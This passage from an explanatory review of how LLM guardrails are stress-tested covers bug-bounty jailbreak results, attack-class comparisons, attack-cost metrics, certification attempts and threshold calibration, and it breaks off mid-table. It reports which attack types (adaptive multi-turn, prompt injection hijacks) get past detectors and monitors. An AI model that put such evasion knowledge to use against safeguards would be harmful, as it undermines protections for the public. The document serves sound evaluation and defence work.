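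A public trial in February 2025 partly closed that gap. Like the practical version, it focused on chemical weapons, this time with eight questions. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours. The result depended on the trial's length. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

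Two conditions of the test helped the attackers, although the successful jailbreak was still real. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but in normal operation it could have updated them or investigated persistent users. Participants also got a quick assessment of each answer from an automatic grader, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

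### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method on four systems. Attackers tried to get each system to answer eight weapons questions, and the pass mark was again half the unguarded model's score. They call an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Answered all eight | Production traffic refused |
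|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. This is a good result for a system that refuses only one request in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, reports that the system requires about 1% more computation.

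The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it appears in the table. If the production system were as easy to break as the two guard models in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and at most one almost half of the time. Even at the earlier generation's rate, they would produce at most one about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the version of Claude under attack. The evidence that the production system is harder to break than its predecessors is encouraging but limited, and much weaker than the evidence that it takes less compute to run.

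The final system's advantage in refusals also depends on which system it is compared with. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The earlier generation in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the system with two guard models in sequence. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who is looking, and the same caution applies to the report that nobody found one for the production system.

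### What the success criterion leaves out

An attack that gets answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as high-risk in these tests, let alone universal. The programmer Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because they were mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step of a long process and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose such a process has ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the rate Sharma and colleagues took from their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

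The argument is reasonable for that attacker, but it doesn't cover a trained chemist who is missing one step and has a 60% chance of getting it. It also assumes that successes on different questions are independent, which is doubtful because a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on similar ones. That would make a complete set of answers more likely than 0.6%. In the 2025 study, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest, so the result depends on which questions the tester picks. A full report would give the number of successes for every question and the most that one person could obtain by combining several attacks, as Sharma and colleagues did.

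The pass mark is another compromise. Jailbreaks often make the model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. An attacker may therefore get a long answer with serious mistakes. But an answer that earns 45% of the unguarded model's points counts as a failed attack even if it contains the one fact the attacker needed.

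### Comparing guardrails by class of attack

Anthropic's tests cover one company's guardrail in depth. An operator choosing among public guardrails needs a broader comparison, which Wang and colleagues provide. They group jailbreaks into five classes: manual (written by people), optimisation-based (found by numerical search), generation-based (written by another language model), implicit (with disguised intent) and multi-turn (spread over a conversation). They measure security by how often attacks succeed and how often attacks get past the guardrail, efficiency by added delay and memory use, and usefulness by the false-positive rate.

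The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, an older open model, with some of the guardrails in the study. The rate for each class of attack except manual is the average of two attacks.

| Guardrail | Manual | Optimisation | Generation | Implicit | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 31% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama Guard, on prompts | 6% | 6% | 30% | 7% | 57% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% | 57% |
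| WildGuard, on prompts | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 53% |
| SelfDefend, judging intent | 2% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 55% |
| GradientCuff | 2% | 4% | 22% | 2% | 38% |

At most 2% of attacks in each of the first three classes (manual, optimisation-based and generation-based) succeeded against either WildGuard or GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner did slightly better on the first two classes and slightly worse on the third. SelfDefend and GradientCuff did best on disguised intent, but Llama 3 already refused most of those attacks without a guardrail, so those results do little to distinguish the guardrails. Only GradientCuff made much difference to multi-turn attacks. It also had the highest false-positive rate on ordinary instructions, 8.3%, so some of that protection may come from blocking more prompts of every kind.

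The multi-turn average hides the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed set of 600 multi-turn prompts succeeded 23% of the time against the unguarded model and 14% of the time when GuardReasoner checked the prompts. An adaptive multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner. An operator who tested only the fixed set would conclude that GuardReasoner stops more than a third of multi-turn attacks.

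Wang and colleagues also combine their measures into one score, which ranks Prompt Guard first and GuardReasoner on prompts last. Prompt Guard is small and fast, but it let through 60% of the attacks on average. GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate, but it ranked last because it was slow and needed the most memory. The score gives five measures equal weight, so delay and memory together count for as much as security. That might suit a shop's chatbot, but it would be a strange choice for a model that could help with weapons, so the separate measures are more useful than the total.

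### Could a proof replace the attackers?

Attackers test only the inputs they think of, however good they are. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead to prove that a guardrail blocks every point in a region.

They don't attempt this for text, because there is no obvious way to define a region of sentences with similar meanings. They work with the classifier's activations just before its final step, where every text has become a list of numbers x. The final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score:

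z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The score always rises with z. Suppose the region is a box, where each number lies between a lower and an upper limit. The lowest score is then at the corner where each number with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each number with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If the classifier blocks that corner, it blocks the entire box.

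For example, suppose a guardrail computes its score from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, using z = 2x₁ − x₂. In a box where x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest score is at the corner (1, 1), where z is 1 and the score is 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail therefore provably blocks every point in the box. If x₂ can go up to 3, the lowest score is at (1, 3), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the guardrail fails to block some points in the box.

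Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers and drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 known toxic prompts. In every arrangement of boxes they tried, at least one box contained a point that the classifier would miss. This is less alarming than it sounds because the classifiers had already given some of those prompts scores as low as 0.002. Any box containing a missed prompt has to fail, and running the prompts would have revealed the problem without the boxes. No one can convert the points back into text, so the worst corner of a box may not correspond to any sentence.

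A second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculates how much of the distribution lies above the threshold. Kezins and colleagues call this a probabilistic certificate. It gives results that are hard to square with the classifiers' measured performance:

| Classifier built on | AUROC | Detection rate on 100 toxic prompts | Share of the distribution above the threshold |
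|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 100% | 80% |

GPT-2 has the lowest AUROC of the classifiers but the best certificate. The share seems to depend at least as much on how well a bell curve fits the activations as on how well the classifier detects toxic text. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then also flags 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

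Even a perfect certificate would cover little of what an operator worries about. The prompts were all toxic speech, with nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. For Llama, a single box around known toxic prompts contained only 23% of new ones, so a proof about that box would not apply to most unseen toxic text. The proof also covers only the last step of the classifier, not the many layers that turn text into activations, where an attacker has most to gain. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe missed every fluent attack because the attacks had moved its scores into the range of harmless prompts. A certificate for the region around plain harmful prompts would still have been valid, but it would not have stopped any of these attacks.

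## Should resistance to attack be reported as a rate or as a cost?

Because an attacker can keep trying, an attack success rate has to come with the number of tries. If each try has a chance p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The table also applies the formula to two rates from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests. In the company's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

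| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On one try, the weaker model is 38 times as likely to fail. After 1,000 tries, an attacker would almost certainly have beaten both.

The choice between reporting a rate and a cost matters mainly because real tries aren't independent. If they were, an attacker who succeeded with probability p on each try would need 1/p tries on average, and anyone could multiply that by the price of a try to get the cost. Without independence, the actual cost can be higher or lower than this calculation gives.

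The formula overstates the attacker's chances because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose a model always answers one request in 100 and always refuses the other 99, for an average of 1%. An attacker who wants an answer to one of the 99 still won't have it after 1,000 tries. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), found this kind of clustering when Grok 4.5 was given 360 harmful requests ten times each, without any jailbreak. The model answered 15 of them at least once, all among the 180 technical requests that didn't state a harmful purpose.

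Some participants also seem more likely to succeed than others. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the contest, an average of more than 1,200 each, and that 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

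The formula may understate the result for an attacker who revises each attempt after seeing why the last one failed, because that attacker has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. It probably overstates what someone gains by repeating a fixed attack.

A rate can also hide progress. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, testers eventually broke every system they tried, but the time they needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

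### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, reports how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against four models, using 360 harmful requests split evenly across five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). An attack counts as universal if it gets a usable answer to at least three quarters of the requests in one domain, or 54 of the 72.

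FAR.AI's toolkit assembles attacks from known building blocks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. Running every combination on every request was impractical, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least four went on to 24 more, and those that succeeded on half of those 24 went on to the full 72.

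| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The conditions were nearly identical. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower reasoning setting during the first screening, but that should have made them easier to break, so it doesn't explain their better results.

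For the two models that FAR.AI broke, the price is what it spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's price is 4.8 times Grok's, partly because the search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and partly because testing Gemini cost about 1.4 times as much. If a company doubled what it charges users, its model would therefore cost twice as much to break, even with the same guardrails.

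The gap between the two models is proportionally smaller for the expert's combinations than for the random ones. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Gemini may be only slightly harder than Grok for a skilled attacker to break.

The $14,000 figure was calculated differently, because the search found no universal jailbreaks and so there was no number of successes to divide by. If three combinations in 1,000 were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test more than 300 combinations. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into a minimum cost of about $14,200. They give the same minimum for Claude and GPT in every domain, and for Grok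 and Gemini in biology, because no attack was universal in those cases either. The minimum therefore depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 could actually cost $15,000, or there might be none to find.

For Grok, $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, but no jailbreak was universal in biology. The launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain.

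The count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than it seems, because FAR.AI's automatic judge often missed successful attacks. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful attacks in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. But some attacks can clear the bar, as ten did against the older Grok 4.3. The better explanation for the zero is probably that Grok's and Gemini's outer filters blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer.

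### A price for one jailbreak

Dividing total spending by the number of successes gives a poor picture of a real attacker, who needs only one jailbreak, wants to know that it is reliable, and gains little from ten variants of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a second price, which is roughly

cost = price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tested × duplication factor

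Suppose each try costs 5 cents. The attacker tests each candidate attack on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. One candidate in ten survives and gets another 95 tries, because confirming a 75% success rate takes 103 tries in total. Each candidate therefore takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries. If one candidate in 50 passes both steps, and the successful attacks contain only half as many distinct ideas as there are attacks, the cost per distinct idea is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50.

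The second method ranks the models in the same order but ranks the domains differently. With the simple average, cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break, at $24. With the second method, it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke, at $206, and chemical weapons are the cheapest, at $102. A developer who wanted to fix the cheapest domain first would therefore start with cyber under the simple average and chemical weapons under the second method. The second method is probably the better guide, since near-identical jailbreaks may all stop working after one fix.

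Even the second price depends heavily on how clever the attacker is. An attacker who skips the eight-request screening and fully tests every candidate pays about 5 to 11 times as much, depending on the model and domain. So the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

Timm and colleagues state similar limits. Their prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and puts little thought into using it. Someone without the toolkit might pay more, and an expert might pay less. The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, a large omission because such attacks often defeat guardrails that stop fixed ones. This omission explains how Timm and colleagues could find no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK AI Security Institute found some in its own testing.

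FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to resist well-known attacks and easily found combinations of them. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already use, so the standard suits a government department that wants to exclude badly guarded models from a purchase. But a model that passes may still be insecure, so the standard can't establish whether it is safe enough to release.

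The leaderboard also has no harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before the model answered, but the test doesn't measure how many legitimate chemistry or security questions the same filters would block.

The order of the models may already be out of date. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security vendor F5, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on F5's own index. In a later table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 ranks third with 93.3, just above Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.3. F5 uses a different test, so Grok 4.7 may not pass FAR.AI's, but the result suggests that buyers shouldn't apply a price from July to a company's next model.

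### Counting the attacker's computation

The effort an attack takes can also be measured in computation, which doesn't change when a company changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the arithmetic operations an attack needs, including those of the target model and any model that helps the attacker. It allows up to ten tries per request and plots how the share of requests on which the attack succeeds grows with the computation used. It then uses this curve to find the average computation per request at the point where that share reaches half.

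Which of two models ranks as safer can depend on whether a tester reports how often attacks succeed or how much computation they take. Attacks based on ready-made templates succeeded within ten tries on 86% of requests to the open model Qwen3-4B and 90% of requests to the final version of Tulu 3, another open model. Qwen looks slightly safer by that measure, but it took less computation to break. Succeeding on half of the requests took 21.2 trillion operations for Qwen and 25.7 trillion for Tulu.

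Tulu's advantage may have little to do with its safety training. It has 8 billion parameters and Qwen has 4 billion, so every answer from Tulu takes about twice as much computation. Model size also complicates one of the paper's main findings, that larger models are much harder to break by numerical search. The computation needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, but the largest version is also about 15 times the size of the smallest, so we would expect most of that increase from size alone. The largest version does seem somewhat more resistant, because the success rate within ten tries also fell, from 99% to 73%.

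The full curve of attack success against attacker effort can be more informative than either summary. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, using attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The safety-trained version was easier to break than the original with a small budget but harder with a larger one. A developer worried about casual misuse and one worried about persistent attackers could reasonably choose different versions. The class of attack mattered even more, since numerical search broke the safety-trained version on 67% of requests and the original on 36%.

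This measure suits open models, because people who attack them on their own hardware pay for the computation. It suits hosted chatbots less well, because attackers pay the company's price per word and may lose their accounts. It also leaves out the attacker's time, which could be the largest expense. The study used small models and at most ten tries, so its numbers don't show what breaking a leading commercial model would cost.

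### When a cost hides partial success

Both cost measures count only attacks that reach a cut-off, which is three quarters of the requests for FAR.AI and half for Ehghaghi and colleagues.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on each of two models. Every attack on model A works on half of the requests. Against model B, ten attacks work on 80% of requests and the rest never work. The average success rate is 50% for A and 0.8% for B, so B looks far safer when resistance is reported as a rate. But by FAR.AI's definition, B has ten universal jailbreaks and A has none, so A looks safer when resistance is reported as a cost.

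Both rankings are valid. An attacker who needs dozens of answers for a long project would prefer B, because one good jailbreak provides most of them. An attacker who needs only one answer would prefer A and would probably get that answer after two or three attacks. Testers should decide which of these attackers worries them before they choose a measure.

Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one open model and sent them to another, Qwen3-8B. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and the success rate had levelled off by then, so more tries would probably have added little. The cost of succeeding on half of the requests is therefore infinite, which sounds like complete safety to a reader who doesn't also see the 15% figure.

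Gray Swan's safeguard benchmarks avoid cut-offs by reporting the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. On requests for help with biological weapons, the November 2026 figures are 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. On chemical weapons, they are 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%, in the same order. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

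A single-attempt rate works well for comparing successive versions of a model, or for estimating how many of a large number of casual attempts will succeed. It is a poor guide to whether one determined person will succeed, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each success could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a grading system that aims to reflect that harm. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system.

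### Comparing attacked and ordinary performance

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, reports how much a model's safety drops under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define this Resilience Gap as

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts − share of safe answers to the same prompts under attack

The same judge grades both sets of answers, so the difference between them can't come from a change of judge. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.8 percentage points for 39 text models, 35 of which got a lower safety grade under attack. For five models that also accept images, the average was 25.3 points.

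A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 85% under attack has a gap of 14 points. One that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points, but it gives three times as many unsafe answers under attack. The gap is most useful to an operator who has already approved a model after an ordinary safety test and wants to know how far to trust that result. Goel and colleagues suggest setting a maximum gap for each type of harm before release, but an operator who does this should also set a minimum level of safety under attack. The draft benchmark can't help anyone choose a product, because MLCommons tested only models with publicly available weights and didn't name them in the results.

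Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which is meant to help buyers choose between AI models. The company, which compares models for buyers, launched the index on December 1, 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives the first more weight. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

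The weight can decide the ranking, though. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model Y scores 95% on both. Y wins if the two count equally, but X wins if refusals make up more than about 79% of the score. A school might prefer X and a hospital laboratory might prefer Y, so buyers should look at the two shares separately before relying on the total.

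The index also treats open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where external guardrails may be running, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. The open-model scores are a fair representation of what a criminal would face, since a criminal can download the model and leave the classifiers out. They are less representative for a company that plans to run an open model behind a guard model, because they leave out the guard model's protection. That company needs to test the model with its own guardrails switched on.

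## Why must calibration be kept separate from robustness testing?

Suppose a company runs an open model behind its own guard model and finds that a third of its test attacks get through. It lowers the guard model's blocking threshold until only 5% do, then reports 5% as its attack success rate. The figure is correct for those attacks but misleading, because the company used them to choose the threshold and hasn't tested how the guardrail handles others. The lower threshold also blocks more legitimate requests, and the attack test doesn't measure how many.

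### A worked example

A hypothetical guardrail gives harmless texts scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for known harmful texts follow a normal distribution with the same spread but an average of 4. The developer is willing to block 1% of harmless texts, so they set the threshold at 2.33. About 95% of the known harmful texts score above that.

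An attacker then finds a way to reword harmful requests that lowers their average score to 2. The guardrail now catches only 37% of the reworded requests. But its false-positive rate is still 1% because the harmless texts haven't changed, so the calibration is as accurate as before.

The developer could lower the threshold to 0.36, which would catch 95% of the reworded requests but would also block 36% of harmless texts. If the attacker then lowers the average to 1, this threshold catches only 74%.

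| Threshold | Harmless texts blocked | Known harmful texts caught | First attack caught | Second attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.36 | 36% | over 99.9% | 95% | 74% |

The first attack lowered the guardrail's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.92, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that. A reader who saw only the two 95% figures would wrongly conclude that the guardrail handles this attack as well as it handles ordinary harmful texts.

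### How reused data flatters a threshold

Developers choose a setting because it did well on a particular set of texts, and part of doing well is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a guardrail on 100 harmful texts, and every version has a true catch rate of 80%. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best version will appear to catch about 87%, but it will probably catch about 80% of fresh harmful texts.

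Adjusting a single threshold on a large dataset is less risky, because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same decisions. In *GuardNet*, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised one detector's F1 score from about 0.77 to 0.92. Much of that gain may be real, but measuring how much requires data that wasn't used to choose the threshold. *GuardNet* warns against tuning on the final test set.

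A threshold can miss its target for reasons other than reused data. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing. A threshold chosen on validation data to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4% of new ones, while a threshold set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails flagged 0.8%. Luck can't explain a gap that large, because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation data, and the 1% limit allowed only 17. A likelier cause is the way the threshold rule handled ties, which were common because Claude gave only 11 different scores. With BERT, a small model that gave 1,176 different scores, the two methods flagged 0.8% and 0.6%.

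Data can also carry over from one stage to the next without anyone choosing to reuse it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset also appeared in its training data. In this case, leaving them out only lowered the probe's detection rate at a 5% false-positive budget from 72% to 71%, but Gao had to check to know that. Young suspected such an overlap but could not confirm it.

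### Guarantees that assume no attacker

The guarantee behind a split-conformal threshold depends on new texts coming from the same source as the calibration texts, a condition called exchangeability. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that exchangeability "fails by design" when someone picks the test inputs after seeing the calibration set.

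In the worked example, the attacker didn't even need to break the guarantee, because it covered only harmless texts.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) calibrates on attacks instead, using recorded malicious conversations to decide when to cut off a long conversation. It guarantees a limit on the share of malicious conversations in which a jailbreak succeeds before the cutoff, but only if future attackers behave like the recorded ones. The paper suggests hiring randomly chosen teams of testers, which is sensible, but real attackers will change their methods once they meet the guardrail. The limit also means little without a false-positive rate, because a guardrail could satisfy it by ending every conversation immediately.

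Harmless traffic can also differ from the calibration data, even without an attacker. Under a bound from Bista and colleagues, a guaranteed limit of 1% rises to as much as 11% if one in ten harmless texts is of a kind missing from the calibration set.

A detector can block far more harmless prompts in real use than its calibration intended. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 200 tidy, human-written instructions, aiming to block 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, blocked between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the guarded model. With Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of prompts across twelve attack classes, but that result is much less impressive at the real false-positive rate of 23.6% than it would be at 5%. A mistake in calibration can therefore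 make a stress test look better than it should.

### Average errors and errors that somebody looks for

A guardrail can catch 95% of ordinary harmful texts in validation and still fail a stress test against an attacker who keeps trying. Both results can be correct, because validation estimates the guardrail's average performance, while testers use stress tests to look for exceptions.

A low overall calibration error doesn't show that a guardrail is robust, because it can hide very poor scores on attacks. Liu and colleagues found that attacks raised calibration error. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for prompt injection, on 778 harmless documents and 60 with harmful instructions hidden in them. The detector's expected calibration error was 6.2% overall and 90.7% on the attacks alone. The overall figure could stay low because attacks made up only 7.2%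 of the documents.

A guardrail's detection rate on attacks may not show how much harm it prevents. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, and 27 of them got harmful answers. They then added a filter that reads the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part of the prompt) and set its threshold to block about 5% of harmless prompts. The filter detected 35 of the 100 requests but blocked only 4 of the 27 that had worked, which reduced harmful answers by about 15%.

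Twenty-seven successes is a small number, and a second judge counted only 14. But under both judges, the successful attacks tended to get lower scores than the failed ones. Biswas didn't find this pattern with prompt injection, where the attacks that detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. The relation between score and success seems to vary with the detector and the attack, which is another reason to test the whole system.

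### Did the guardrail change, or only the threshold?

A developer who retrains a guardrail and moves its threshold at the same time can't tell which change reduced attack success. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows how much the threshold alone can affect attack success. It measured how many of 88 test requests got past a guard model, and past a retrained version of it, at thresholds that flagged different shares of WildChat.

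| WildChat prompts flagged | Got past the original | Got past the retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 36% |
| 1% | 78% | 8% |
| 5% | 35% | 2% |
| 10% | 31% | 1% |

Moving the original guard model's threshold from 1% to 10% cut leaks by more than half without improving the model. A tester who compared the original at 5% with the retrained version at 0.1% would see nearly equal leak rates (35% and 36%) and might decide that the retraining had failed. But with both at 1%, the retrained version let through about a tenth as many requests as the original.

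*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the threshold as part of what is being tested. Under its scheme, two results are directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, prompts, judge and all relevant settings match. The Guarded-V2X study changed its threshold between stages, which makes its results harder to compare.

### Studies that locked the threshold first

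Several 2026 studies keep a threshold fixed while changing the inputs. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, then used the same threshold on other kinds of text. The table compares jailbreak prompts with "hijacks", which are instructions hidden in a document that make the model do a different task.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC on hijacks |
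|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 69% | 39.7% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1% | 69% | 14.5% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8% | 97% | 2.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B used as a detector | 8% | 81% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

Qwen and ProtectAI both miss most hijacks, but for different reasons. Qwen ranks hijacks well above harmless documents, but its threshold is too high for documents, so it flags 0.1% of harmless ones instead of the intended 1%. The developer could fix much of this by recalibrating on harmless documents, without using any attacks. ProtectAI is slightly worse than chance at ranking hijacks above harmless documents, so lowering its threshold would mostly make it flag more harmless ones. It needs retraining or replacing. If Biswas had picked a new threshold for every test, these two problems would have been harder to tell apart.

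Biswas puts more emphasis on the finding that the detectors are very confident when they miss an attack. The three purpose-built detectors gave missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being safe. But this is largely because their thresholds for flagging an attack were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so the average couldn't have been lower than 97%.

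Luo and colleagues also argue that thresholds fail before rankings do. When they moved their filter from its original data to WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes, AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Part of the drop in F1 occurred because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which differed between the two datasets. After they reweighted both to an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts and chose the threshold on the original data, F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.790, close to the 0.796 that the best possible threshold would have given. The chosen threshold therefore transferred almost perfectly in this test, although the filter still ranked prompts less well on WildJailbreak.

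Gao's stricter test used monitors that read an AI agent's activations to predict whether the agent will obey an injected instruction. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration cases, locked them, and then ran the test once. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the monitor at 18.7% would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms, so the two sets probably differed in some unnoticed way. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the same monitor caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases.

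Gao decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases. It produced 38, so Gao reported it as having insufficient support instead of adding two more. If researchers can add cases after seeing the results, they can stop when the results look good.

### Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) gives the clearest example of a locked threshold. Its guardrail, DonkeyRail, is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents that handle email. It flags a reply that closely resembles the emails the agent has read, since the agent may be copying an instruction onward. As a harmless stand-in, Xiao used a request to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. The request counted as spreading if the next two agents both did the sum.

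Before collecting any data, Xiao decided to score 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that at most three of them (1.6%) would trigger false alarms. This rule doesn't use attacks or test results. Xiao then tested the guardrail on another 192 legitimate replies, for which the requests were worded differently and the emails had different formats.

| | Default threshold | Locked threshold |
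|---|---|---|
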